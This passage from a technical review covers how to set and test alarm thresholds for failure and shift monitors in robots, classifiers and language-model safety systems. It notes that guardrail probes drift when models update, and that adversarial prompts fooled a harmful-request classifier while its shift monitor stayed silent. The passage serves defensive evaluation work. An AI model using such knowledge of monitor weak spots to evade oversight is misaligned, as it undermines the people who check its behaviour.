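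Reports should give counts as well as percentages. A reader can recalculate the interval from "three failures in 500 randomly chosen silent cases out of 9,800" but not from "51% detection". Reports should also give the number of independent recordings alongside the number of frames. When a test finds no failures, Reichherzer and colleagues insist that "zero is not a rate" and that evaluators should report an upper limit instead. They cite a safety evaluation that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a language model. If the runs were independent, that result supports a rate below 0.11%, which would still allow about 1,000 instances in a million runs.

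## Setting the alarm threshold and checking that it holds

Engineers usually have to set a monitor's alarm threshold with few or no examples of failure. A common solution is to set it using only successes. This controls the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate, which depends on how well the monitor's score separates failures from successes.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn past scores into a threshold with a stated error rate. To apply it to a robot, the engineer runs the monitor on N successful episodes that played no part in training it and notes the highest score in each. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak at position

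⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest and rounding up. With 19 episodes and a 5% target, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks.

If a new successful episode comes from the same conditions as the 19, its peak is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 peaks. It raises a false alarm only if its peak is the highest, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. With 18 episodes, the formula gives position 19, which doesn't exist, so 18 successes are too few for a 5% target. Because the rule uses the peak of each episode, the 5% applies to whole episodes, not single frames.

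### FAIL-Detect and FIPER

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which lets the threshold change during an episode. A robot's scores often rise and fall with the stages of its task, so a constant threshold has to be higher than the scores in the highest-scoring stage. FAIL-Detect can use many different scores, and the best one in the paper's tests comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into standard random noise. The score is the sum of the squared noise values, which are too large when an observation is unfamiliar.

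To set the threshold, the engineer first averages the score at each time step over some of the successful episodes. The engineer then finds the largest deviation from that average in each remaining successful episode, scaled by how much scores normally vary. The threshold at each step is the average plus a margin wide enough to cover 95% of those deviations.

For one type of robot policy, the margin came from hundreds of simulated episodes, but some margins for real robots came from only 12 to 18 episodes. If the threshold is the largest of 12 deviations, a new successful episode has a 1/13 (7.7%) chance of exceeding it, so these calibrations could not meet the 5% target even in unchanged conditions. Xu and colleagues also tried targets from 1% to 10% and found the choice made little difference on the real robots, because with so few episodes several targets lead to the same threshold.

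FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues that a simple clock often matched, combines two scores. The first is the error a network makes when copying the outputs of a fixed random network. The copying network is trained on observations from successful episodes, so it copies badly on unfamiliar ones. The second score is the entropy of many action plans sampled for the same observation, which measures how widely they scatter over a grid of possible positions. Entropy suits robots better than variance because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has plans that differ greatly even when it isn't uncertain about either route.

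FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds, so if each score keeps its false-alarm rate below α, the pair does too. Römer and colleagues prove this bound for two types of threshold. A third type, which takes a separate quantile of the calibration scores at every time step, has no such guarantee because false alarms accumulate over the episode. They calibrated on 50 successes per simulated task and 10 per real one, and averaged the results over targets from 1% to 10%:

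| Threshold | Bound applies | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band that varies over time | yes | 72% | 16% |
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% |
| Separate quantile at each step | no | 91% | 35% |

FIPER's main published results use the third type. Even the other two raised false alarms far more often than the average target of 5.5%. One likely reason is that the test included successes under shifted conditions, which the bound doesn't cover. Another is that Römer and colleagues trained the copying network and set the thresholds on the same episodes. A network makes smaller errors on its own training data, which lowers the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the proof requires separate episodes but report that reusing the training episodes worked well.

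### What the 5% leaves open

The conformal rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the true false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher. If the threshold is the largest of 19 peaks, its true rate exceeds x whenever all 19 peaks fall below the level that a share x of successes exceed. The probability of this is (1 − x)¹⁹, so there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

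Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, provide a published case with exactly these numbers. They set a separate threshold for each of four surgical training tasks, such as picking up a needle, using 19 successful episodes and a 5% target. The monitor predicts how the camera image should change given the robot's commands, and its score measures how implausible the actual change is. They tested it on 80 further successes and 320 failures, along with other scores that they calibrated in the same way:

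| Score | Camera | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible change | on the wrist | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| Implausible change | fixed | 0% | 46.2% |
| Unfamiliar image, adapted from FAIL-Detect | on the wrist | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | fixed | 1.2% | 1.6% |

All four rows meet the 5% target, including one where the monitor misses nearly every failure. The conformal rule sets the threshold without using any failed episodes, so meeting the target doesn't show whether the score is useful. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of episodes would have the same guarantee.

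The tests also include a high false alarm rate that chance can explain. With the wrist camera, a score based on the size of the prediction error flagged 4 of 20 successes (20%) on one task. If the 19 calibration episodes and the 20 test episodes come from the same conditions, a rate this high occurs when the four highest of the 39 peaks all land in the test set. The probability of that is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17)/(39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or about 6%. With more than a dozen combinations of score and camera on four tasks, a few such results are expected.

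The main result probably also overstates the monitor's performance slightly. When Huang and colleagues trained the monitor four times from different random starting points, the false alarm rate with the wrist camera averaged 4.7% and the detection rate averaged 93.4%. The monitor also detected 98.7% of the 230 failures they induced, compared with 87.8% of the 90 that arose on their own.

### A stricter bound

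An engineer who can calibrate only once may want a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average across calibrations. Gao uses a rule that keeps the false-alarm rate below the target with 95% confidence. The simplest version again sets the threshold at the largest calibration score, but it requires more calibration cases.

Let m be the number of independent cases without a failure. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m scores fall below the level that a share α of such cases exceed, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For this to be at most δ,

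m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both 0.05, m must be at least 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the engineer needs 59 non-failures. The same calculation, applied to failures, gave 59 as the number needed to support a 95% detection rate.

| Target false-alarm rate | Cases needed, average rule | Cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

With more cases than the minimum, the threshold can be lower. With 100 cases and a 5% target, the threshold can be as low as the second-largest score under the strict rule, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 2/101, or about 2%. Under the average rule, it can be as low as the fifth-largest score, which gives an average rate of about 5%. The strict rule gives more confidence that the false-alarm rate meets the target, but with its higher threshold, the monitor catches fewer failures.

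The strict rule also makes a stronger assumption than the average rule, which requires only that all orderings of the old and new cases be equally likely. The strict rule's confidence bound requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, and future cases must come from that same distribution. Neither rule's guarantee covers missed failures.

### High AUROC, few detections

Gao applied the strict rule to monitors for language models and agents on four benchmarks. The table gives results for monitors that combine the model's internal values with information visible from outside the model. "Negatives" are cases where the predicted event did not happen.

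| Predicted event | Calibration negatives | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% target | False alarms and detection, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input concerns a high-stakes situation | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| The agent will take an unsafe action | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| The agent will fail a task on a website | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

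On the first two benchmarks, the false-alarm rates stayed within their targets, but the monitors missed at least a fifth of the events despite AUROCs above 0.93.

The contrast between AUROC and detection is sharpest for unsafe actions on the AgentDojo benchmark. A secondary monitor, which averaged the agent's internal values over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. If the cases are independent, the exact 95% upper bound on its detection rate is 7.6%. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection count uses cases of ten attempts. The main monitors, which Gao scored by case, had AUROCs of only about 0.80.

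At the 10% setting, the main monitors raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 negative cases (18.7% to 20.0%). An unlucky calibration set probably doesn't explain this, because Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test cases were evidently different, even though only the tasks were new and the agent, monitor and attack were the same. Gao labels the test's support insufficient because it had 38 positive cases, and Gao had required 40 in advance.

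The website tasks had only 23 independent negatives, and even the 10% target requires 29. With too few negatives, Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as an abstention rather than a success.

Choosing a monitor by AUROC can also lead to worse alarms. On the refusal benchmark, Gao retrained one monitor to concentrate on false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined. A similar attempt for the 5% setting cut detection from 72% to 57%.

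### Tuning on failures as well

If the engineer does have labelled failures, they can choose a threshold that directly balances detection against false alarms. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that no study had yet addressed threshold selection for neural-network monitors in general. They asked how much it matters whether the tuning data contain the shift that the monitor later encounters.

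Their experiment had the same layout as Guérin and colleagues' 54 scenarios, with four scores in each. For every shift, they built four tuning sets and tested the resulting thresholds on new clean images mixed with images under that shift. They counted the network's actual errors as positives.

| Tuning set | Result on the later shift |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | Best choice when the shift is unknown |
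| Clean images and the later shift | Best overall |
| Clean images and the eight other shifts | No better than clean images alone, and worse on one measure |
| Clean images and all nine shifts | Statistically the same as with the eight others |

Tuning the threshold on data with the known shift helped, but only when the data did not also include eight other shifts. In one example, Dang and colleagues found that the extra shifts spread out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs, so the best threshold for the mixture did not suit any single shift. The comparison uses average ranks over 216 combinations of monitor and shift, so it shows which tuning set usually worked better but not how many more failures it caught.

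The metric that the engineer maximizes when setting the threshold also affects detection. In 116 of 864 runs, maximizing F1, which combines detection rate and alarm precision, set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected everything. Balancing the numbers of failures and correct outputs in the tuning data reduced this problem. Maximizing the balanced F1 caught more failures than maximizing the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs accepted, but raised more false alarms. The customary threshold accepts 95% of correct outputs, so it raised fewer false alarms than either method, but both methods did better when Dang and colleagues measured detection and false alarms together.

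These results explain why a monitor can do worse in use than in a published test. Many studies tune the monitor on half of a shifted dataset and test it on the other half, so the tuning data already contain the shift used in the test.

### When the monitored model changes

A threshold that was right at deployment can become wrong when the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that use a language model's activations to flag requests the operator wants to block. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the language model with its next public version without changing the probe or threshold.

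The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 such comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when Mistral-7B was updated from its base version to its instruction-following version. The AUROC fell by only 0.006 in that case, and it changed by no more than that in any other comparison.

AUROC barely changes because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and 15% of harmless requests exceed it. The scores of unwanted requests also rise by 1.3, so the ranking is unchanged.

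The upward shifts also raised the detection rate, from 40% to 79% in the Mistral case. The one large downward shift is more dangerous. After an update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model, detection fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The operator would see fewer alarms and might mistake this for good news.

Eight of the ten increases occurred among nine comparisons that all started from a base model. The other nine mostly covered later updates of instruction-following models, but they also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate were more stable, with five increases of at least twofold.

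### Checks after an update

An operator can look for such changes without new labels by keeping the harmless requests that set the threshold and scoring them again with the new model. The simplest check counts how many now exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim also tested a smoother version, which uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the stored requests' scores before (0) and after (1) the update. For a threshold T, it estimates the change in the false-alarm rate as

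[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above it would be about 15.

The checks were compared on 156 cases, made by attaching probes to different layers of the models in the first group. A case counted as damaged if its false-alarm rate on other harmless requests had doubled or halved.

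| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUROC, or a low AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated change in false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count on stored requests | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The AUROC check needs labelled examples of unwanted requests and still misses almost all the damage. The general test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, detects any difference between the old and new scores, including changes far below the threshold that affect no alarm. Even the direct count is sometimes wrong, because a 1% threshold set on 1,000 stored requests depends on about ten of them.

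About two-thirds of these cases were damaged. If only one update in ten were damaging and the rates stayed the same, half of the warnings from the estimated-change check would be false. This is tolerable because responding to a warning takes little work. The operator can recompute the threshold from the stored requests and the new model. Recomputing it brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group.

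Recomputing the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe detected 35% of unwanted requests at the corrected threshold, compared with 40% before the update. The stored requests must also still resemble the harmless requests that the system receives. Another method is to set the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of recent unlabelled traffic as it did of an earlier sample, but this is risky because the share of unwanted requests can change. When that share rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the resulting threshold was so high that detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

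### When the surroundings change

Robots also encounter new lighting, moved cameras and worn parts. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) adapts both the score and the threshold after each episode, once it is known whether the robot succeeded. The threshold changes only after successes, because only then can an alarm be false. With a target false-alarm rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

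Under any drift, this rule is guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate within 21/N of the 0.10 target after N successes. The total movement of the threshold over those successes equals 0.05 × N × (false-alarm rate − 0.10). Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move by more than 1.05 in total, and dividing 1.05 by 0.05N gives 21/N. This is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes, but after 20 successes it is greater than 1, so the false-alarm rate could be anything.

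In simulated tests, the adapting threshold's false-alarm rate over whole runs was between 8.2% and 8.9% on all the sets of tasks, while a different monitor with a fixed conformal band ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. But when the lighting and the objects changed together, the adapting threshold's false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The robot failed in 45% to 78% of episodes in those conditions. Each condition lasted 60 episodes, so at the highest failure rate the threshold had only about 13 successes to adjust from.

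Updating the threshold after every episode, instead of only after successful ones, would adjust it more often, but alarms on failures would then raise it too. In a test of this variant, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures by the end of the episode. The successes-only rule had a false-alarm rate of 8.2% and flagged 94% of failures. Elapsed time alone could flag every failure in that test with about 10% false alarms, which makes the 94% less impressive.

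Jadhav and colleagues also tried refitting the monitor on recent episodes after a statistical drift test detected a change. On the tasks they used to design their method, the test detected the change a median of 17 episodes late. On all six sets of simulated tasks, the refitted monitor ranked failures less well than one left unchanged.

A new threshold can't help if the score no longer ranks failures above successes. In recordings of real robot arms, an unchanged monitor had an average AUROC of 0.536, close to chance, when applied to a different task with a version of the robot's policy specific to that task. Refitting the monitor's last layer after each episode raised this to 0.656. These recordings don't show how often the adapted monitor would raise false alarms on a real robot, because each monitor had only five episodes for calibration. Even if all five were successes, the average rule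 could not guarantee a false alarm rate below one in six successful episodes.

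## Testing monitors that watch a data stream for harmful shift

Some monitors test a window of recent data as a whole instead of scoring each input. An alarm suggests that conditions have changed, but it doesn't identify which output is wrong. The operator may need to repair the data source, retrain the model or take it out of service.

Pooling inputs makes a shift easier to detect. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another, where the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Scores computed on single images gave shift AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the images are independent, averaging N of them raises an AUROC of A to

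Φ(√N · Φ⁻¹(A))

With A = 0.72, a window of 16 images is enough to reach an AUROC of 0.99. In the experiments, too, larger windows generally raised detection rates, though the best test already did well with 16 images.

The monitor has to wait for the window to fill. Almansour and Tonguz timed the computation but not this wait, which depends on the application. A drone that takes one picture every two seconds needs more than two minutes to fill a window of 64. Its pictures also overlap, so they contain less information than 64 independent ones.

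### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of applying such tests to images. They first reduced each image to a few numbers and then compared the old and new values of those numbers. The classifier's own softmax probabilities worked best, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each class's probability. The KS statistic is

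D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of values at or below z. With K classes, the procedure reports a shift if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α.

The KS test becomes more sensitive as the samples grow. With two samples of n values each, a test at the 5% level reports a shift when its statistic D exceeds about 1.36√(2/n). This threshold is 0.19 for n = 100 but 0.006 for n = 100,000, so a monitor on a high-traffic system will detect differences far too small to matter. A monitor that runs the test every day at the 5% level will also raise about 18 false alarms a year when there is no shift.

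Many shifts are benign. To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggested training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old, labelling the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new, and measuring the model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels, but the model may have a much higher error rate on the most unusual inputs than on the rest.

### A shifted stream and its unshifted control

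A test of a stream monitor must show when the monitor raises an alarm and whether it would have done so without the shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports such a test for four classifiers that flag harmful requests to language models. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To set the alarm threshold, Leong recorded the highest KS value in each of 50 unshifted streams and took the 97th percentile of those values, which allows for repeated testing within a stream.

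Every shifted stream had a paired control with no shift. A run passed only if the alarm came at or after the start of the shift and the control stayed silent. With four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 repetitions, there were 800 runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Alarm after the shift began, control silent | 694 |
| Alarm before the shift began, control silent | 61 |
| Alarm after the shift began, control also raised one | 38 |
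| Alarm before the shift began, control also raised one | 7 |

All 800 shifted streams eventually triggered an alarm, so counting alarms at any time would give a detection rate of 100%. Requiring the alarm to come after the shift began lowers the rate to 91.5%, and requiring that the control trigger no alarm lowers it to 86.8%.

Among the runs that passed, the average delay was 39.7 prompts with the smaller window and 45.6 with the larger, but individual delays varied widely. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with a classifier called DeBERTa and 70 with Llama Guard, while harmful requests with an adversarial suffix took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard. A delay measured on one classifier therefore may not apply to another.

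Slow shifts need a separate test. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a steady 12% of traffic, the KS monitor detected the shift in only 55% of streams and took about 1,400 prompts to do so. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected it in every stream after about 90 prompts.

The controls aren't an independent check, because they use the same 500 prompts as one of the 50 streams that set the threshold. They are also short. The monitor can't raise an alarm until it has received two windows of prompts, which leaves at most 300 prompts in which a false alarm could occur. The monitor raised a false alarm in 5.6% of control runs. If each further stretch of that length had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 stretches would be 69%.

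### Detecting a shift or detecting harm

Leong's earlier prompts were harmless, while the shifted ones were mostly harmful. A classifier would therefore trigger the alarm by correctly giving the harmful prompts high scores, so Leong describes the result as detecting a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

Operators usually care about harmful shifts, meaning those that raise the model's error rate by more than they can tolerate. To test for this, the evaluator needs labels to sort the shifts, and a stream of each type:

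| Stream | Desired behaviour | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Silence | Share of streams with any alarm, and their length |
| Harmless shift | Silence | Share of streams with any alarm |
| Harmful shift | Prompt alarm | Share detected, and delay from the onset of harm |

Ordinary shift tests raise too many false alarms when the shift is harmless. When Leong mixed code, creative writing and conversations into the harmless traffic, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic would reduce this rate, but only for variation that the operator has already recorded.

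*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared detected shift with actual harm on eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The models learned from records before February 2020 and made predictions after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each order, a model gave a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the right answer, fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms but stayed at 99.9% for the sales office that handled the order.

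Three standard tests detected a shift on all eight tasks, but the size of the shift they measured had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the drop in coverage. Eight tasks are too few to estimate a correlation well (an approximate 95% interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8), and one of the tests used a much lower threshold than is customary. The stronger evidence is that a classifier could tell old records from new ones more than 99.9% of the time on every task, whether the model had collapsed or was unharmed. Document numbers probably made this easy because they hardly ever recur, but they caused harm only where a model relied on them heavily.

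On the three tasks where coverage fell by more than 70 points, the models' confidence rose after the shift, so falling confidence would not have been a reliable warning either.

A harmful shift can also leave a monitor's scores almost unchanged. Leong tested 22 adversarial prompts that had made DeBERTa rate harmful requests as safe. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs because the adversarial prompts' scores resembled those of harmless prompts. This is weak evidence about longer attacks, since 22 prompts fill only a small part of the window.

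### D3M: disagreement between plausible models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect harm from the inputs alone. Their method, D3M, uses the fact that many models can fit the same training data. If those models start to disagree on new inputs, the training data did not settle the answers there, and the deployed model may be wrong. The method has three stages:

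1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over logits instead of fixed values. Its average prediction is the deployed model's answer.
2. Draw a batch of held-out inputs from the original distribution and sample many alternative sets of predictions for it. Record the highest share of inputs on which any alternative disagrees with the deployed model. Repeat this for many batches.
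3. In use, compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

With no shift, the last step causes false alarms on about 10% of batches. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives detection rates for batches of 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

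| Shift | Two-sample test on model outputs | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| Newly collected small photographs | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 87% | 96% | 99% |

On the photographs, the two-sample test detected the shift barely more often than it would raise false alarms, while D3M detected it in three-quarters of batches. But D3M is less dependable than its average detection rates suggest, because its detection rate on the heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten training runs.

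The researchers also tested D3M on harmless shift. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tracked its performance in half-year periods. Performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

The theoretical guarantee covers only two-class problems and an idealised version of D3M that searches through every model with a low error on the original data. Given enough inputs, that version keeps false alarms near the target under harmless shift and detects harmful shift. But in the proof, a shift counts as harmful if some well-fitting model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before, even if the deployed model is still right.

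A lemma is meant to connect this definition to actual errors, but it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data. No real shift can satisfy this condition, because that distance is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between them. The claim that D3M raises no alarm under harmless shift therefore rests more on the hospital experiment than on the proof.

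### A change that leaves the inputs alone

D3M also assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same. Without such an assumption, no method that uses only unlabelled data can work. Suppose a website's moderation model is 90% accurate on every type of post. The site then bans a type of post that it used to allow and that makes up 30% of traffic. The model still allows nine in ten of those posts, so its accuracy on them drops to 10% and its overall accuracy to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. People keep writing the same posts and the model gives the same outputs, so a monitor without labels can't detect the drop.

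Everything that an unlabelled monitor can use, including the model's confidence and internal values, is computed from the inputs. If their distribution hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of the monitor's score:

P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change)

The monitor's chance of detecting the change therefore equals its false-alarm rate, whatever the size of the window. Detecting the change requires labels or other information about outcomes.

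### A few labels and many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines a few true labels with many guessed ones. The monitor tracks risk, which is the average loss, or the error rate when each error counts as 1. It raises an alarm when the running average of the risk since deployment provably exceeds the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

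At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled inputs and more unlabelled ones. A second model guesses labels for all of them. In the basic version, the risk estimate is

error rate on unlabelled inputs, by guessed labels
+ error rate on labelled inputs, by true labels
− error rate on labelled inputs, by guessed labels

If these rates are 12%, 20% and 15%, the estimate is 17%. The last two terms correct for the second model's mistakes, so a poor second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The full method uses past data to adjust how much weight the guessed labels get.

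The monitor then computes an upper bound on the original risk and a lower bound on the running risk. The lower bound holds at all steps at once, so frequent checking doesn't add false alarms. If the two bounds fail with probabilities of at most 5% and 20%, as in most of the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 25%. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the data shift, but the labelled inputs must be a random sample of current ones, so it wouldn't hold if an operator labelled only complaints.

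In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs arrived at each step:

| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm, labels and predictions | Alarm, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Questions to a language model | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by only 30 to 40 steps. A method without labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the test. Better predictions shorten the delay more. On the language-model task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

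The running average causes a delay of its own. Suppose the risk is stable for s steps and then jumps by Δ, with a tolerance of ε. Even a monitor that knew the exact risk would have to wait more than

s · ε / (Δ − ε)

steps for the average to pass the limit. After 10,000 good steps, a jump of 20 percentage points with a tolerance of 5 takes 3,333 steps. An operator can restart the average regularly, but each restart begins a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. An evaluator should therefore measure delay from the change itself as well as from the moment the average passes the limit. The harder questions for the language model began at step 200, so the alarm came 300 steps after the change, not 220.

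### Reproducing the shift on old labelled data

Sometimes current labels cannot be obtained at all. A music service that predicts which subscribers will leave may have to wait 37 days to find out. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates current performance by recreating the observed shift on older data with known labels.

They first separate two causes that can look identical in the data. If subscribers listen less, their activity counts fall and more of them leave. If a fault in the data pipeline replaces some counts with zero, the recorded activity also falls, but no more subscribers leave than before. Methods that assume one cause do badly when the other is at work. Importance weighting gives old cases more weight if similar ones are now common, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches new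 cases to old ones and keeps the old labels, which suits a pipeline fault. The table gives their average errors in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both causes were present, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Counterfactual testing therefore reproduces both:

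1. Use the pipeline's own records, such as failed table joins or the age of stored data, to find out which steps have changed.
2. Apply the same faults to the old labelled data. If 60% of ages are now missing, remove ages at that rate and fill the gaps as the pipeline does.
3. Weight the old cases so that the features unaffected by the faults match the current population.
4. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the known labels.

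To estimate what a repair would gain, the engineer repeats the test with one fault removed.

The method has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, and the engineer must decide how large an estimated drop should raise an alarm. It assumes the old data cover the current population, and that cases with the same unaffected features still have the same mix of other features and labels. It can therefore miss a change in the relation between input and label, unless a known pipeline fault caused the change.

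Leest and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with simulated faults. When values were missing, the method's average error in estimating F1 for the music service was 0.068, against 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. On loan defaults, assuming no change was slightly better than the full method (0.029 against 0.034). In most of the tests, the method had full information about the faults, and its errors grew when some faults were not identified.

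A simulated twelve-week deployment at the music service shows what the estimates could add to ordinary shift alarms. In week 6, a failed join affected many subscribers' profiles, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed payment code did more damage. The method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. This fall was in the real data before the simulated faults were added, and its cause is unknown. At a real service, the first labels to reveal it would have arrived more than a month later.

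## What an alarm, or its absence, tells the operator

An operator wants to know how likely an output is to be wrong, both when the monitor raises an alarm and when it does not. These probabilities depend on the system's failure rate as well as on the monitor.

### From the monitor's rates to the operator's odds

With failure rate f, detection rate D and false-alarm rate A, alarm precision is fD / [fD + (1 − f)A], the flagged failures divided by all flagged cases. The silent cases are the missed failures, a share f(1 − D) of all cases, and the correct outputs without an alarm, a share (1 − f)(1 − A), so

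failure rate among silent cases = f(1 − D) / [f(1 − D) + (1 − f)(1 − A)]

This is the selective risk at the chosen threshold. The table applies both formulas to 10,000 cases for a monitor with 80% detection and 5% false alarms.

| | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm | 80 | 1,600 |
| Correct outputs with an alarm | 495 | 400 |
| **Alarm precision** | 80/575 = 13.9% | 1,600/2,000 = 80% |
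| Failures without an alarm | 20 | 400 |
| Correct outputs without an alarm | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| **Failure rate among silent cases** | 20/9,425 = 0.21% | 400/8,000 = 5% |

An operator who has worked under the conditions in the first column has learned that about six alarms in seven are false. If conditions worsen and the failure rate reaches 20%, four alarms in five are real, but they seem no different to the operator. The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring, because a case without an alarm is now five times as likely to be a failure as the average case was under the original conditions.

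The calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by D/A, here 16, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − D)/(1 − A), here 0.21. At a failure rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before an alarm and 16 to 99 after it, which is a failure probability of 13.9%.

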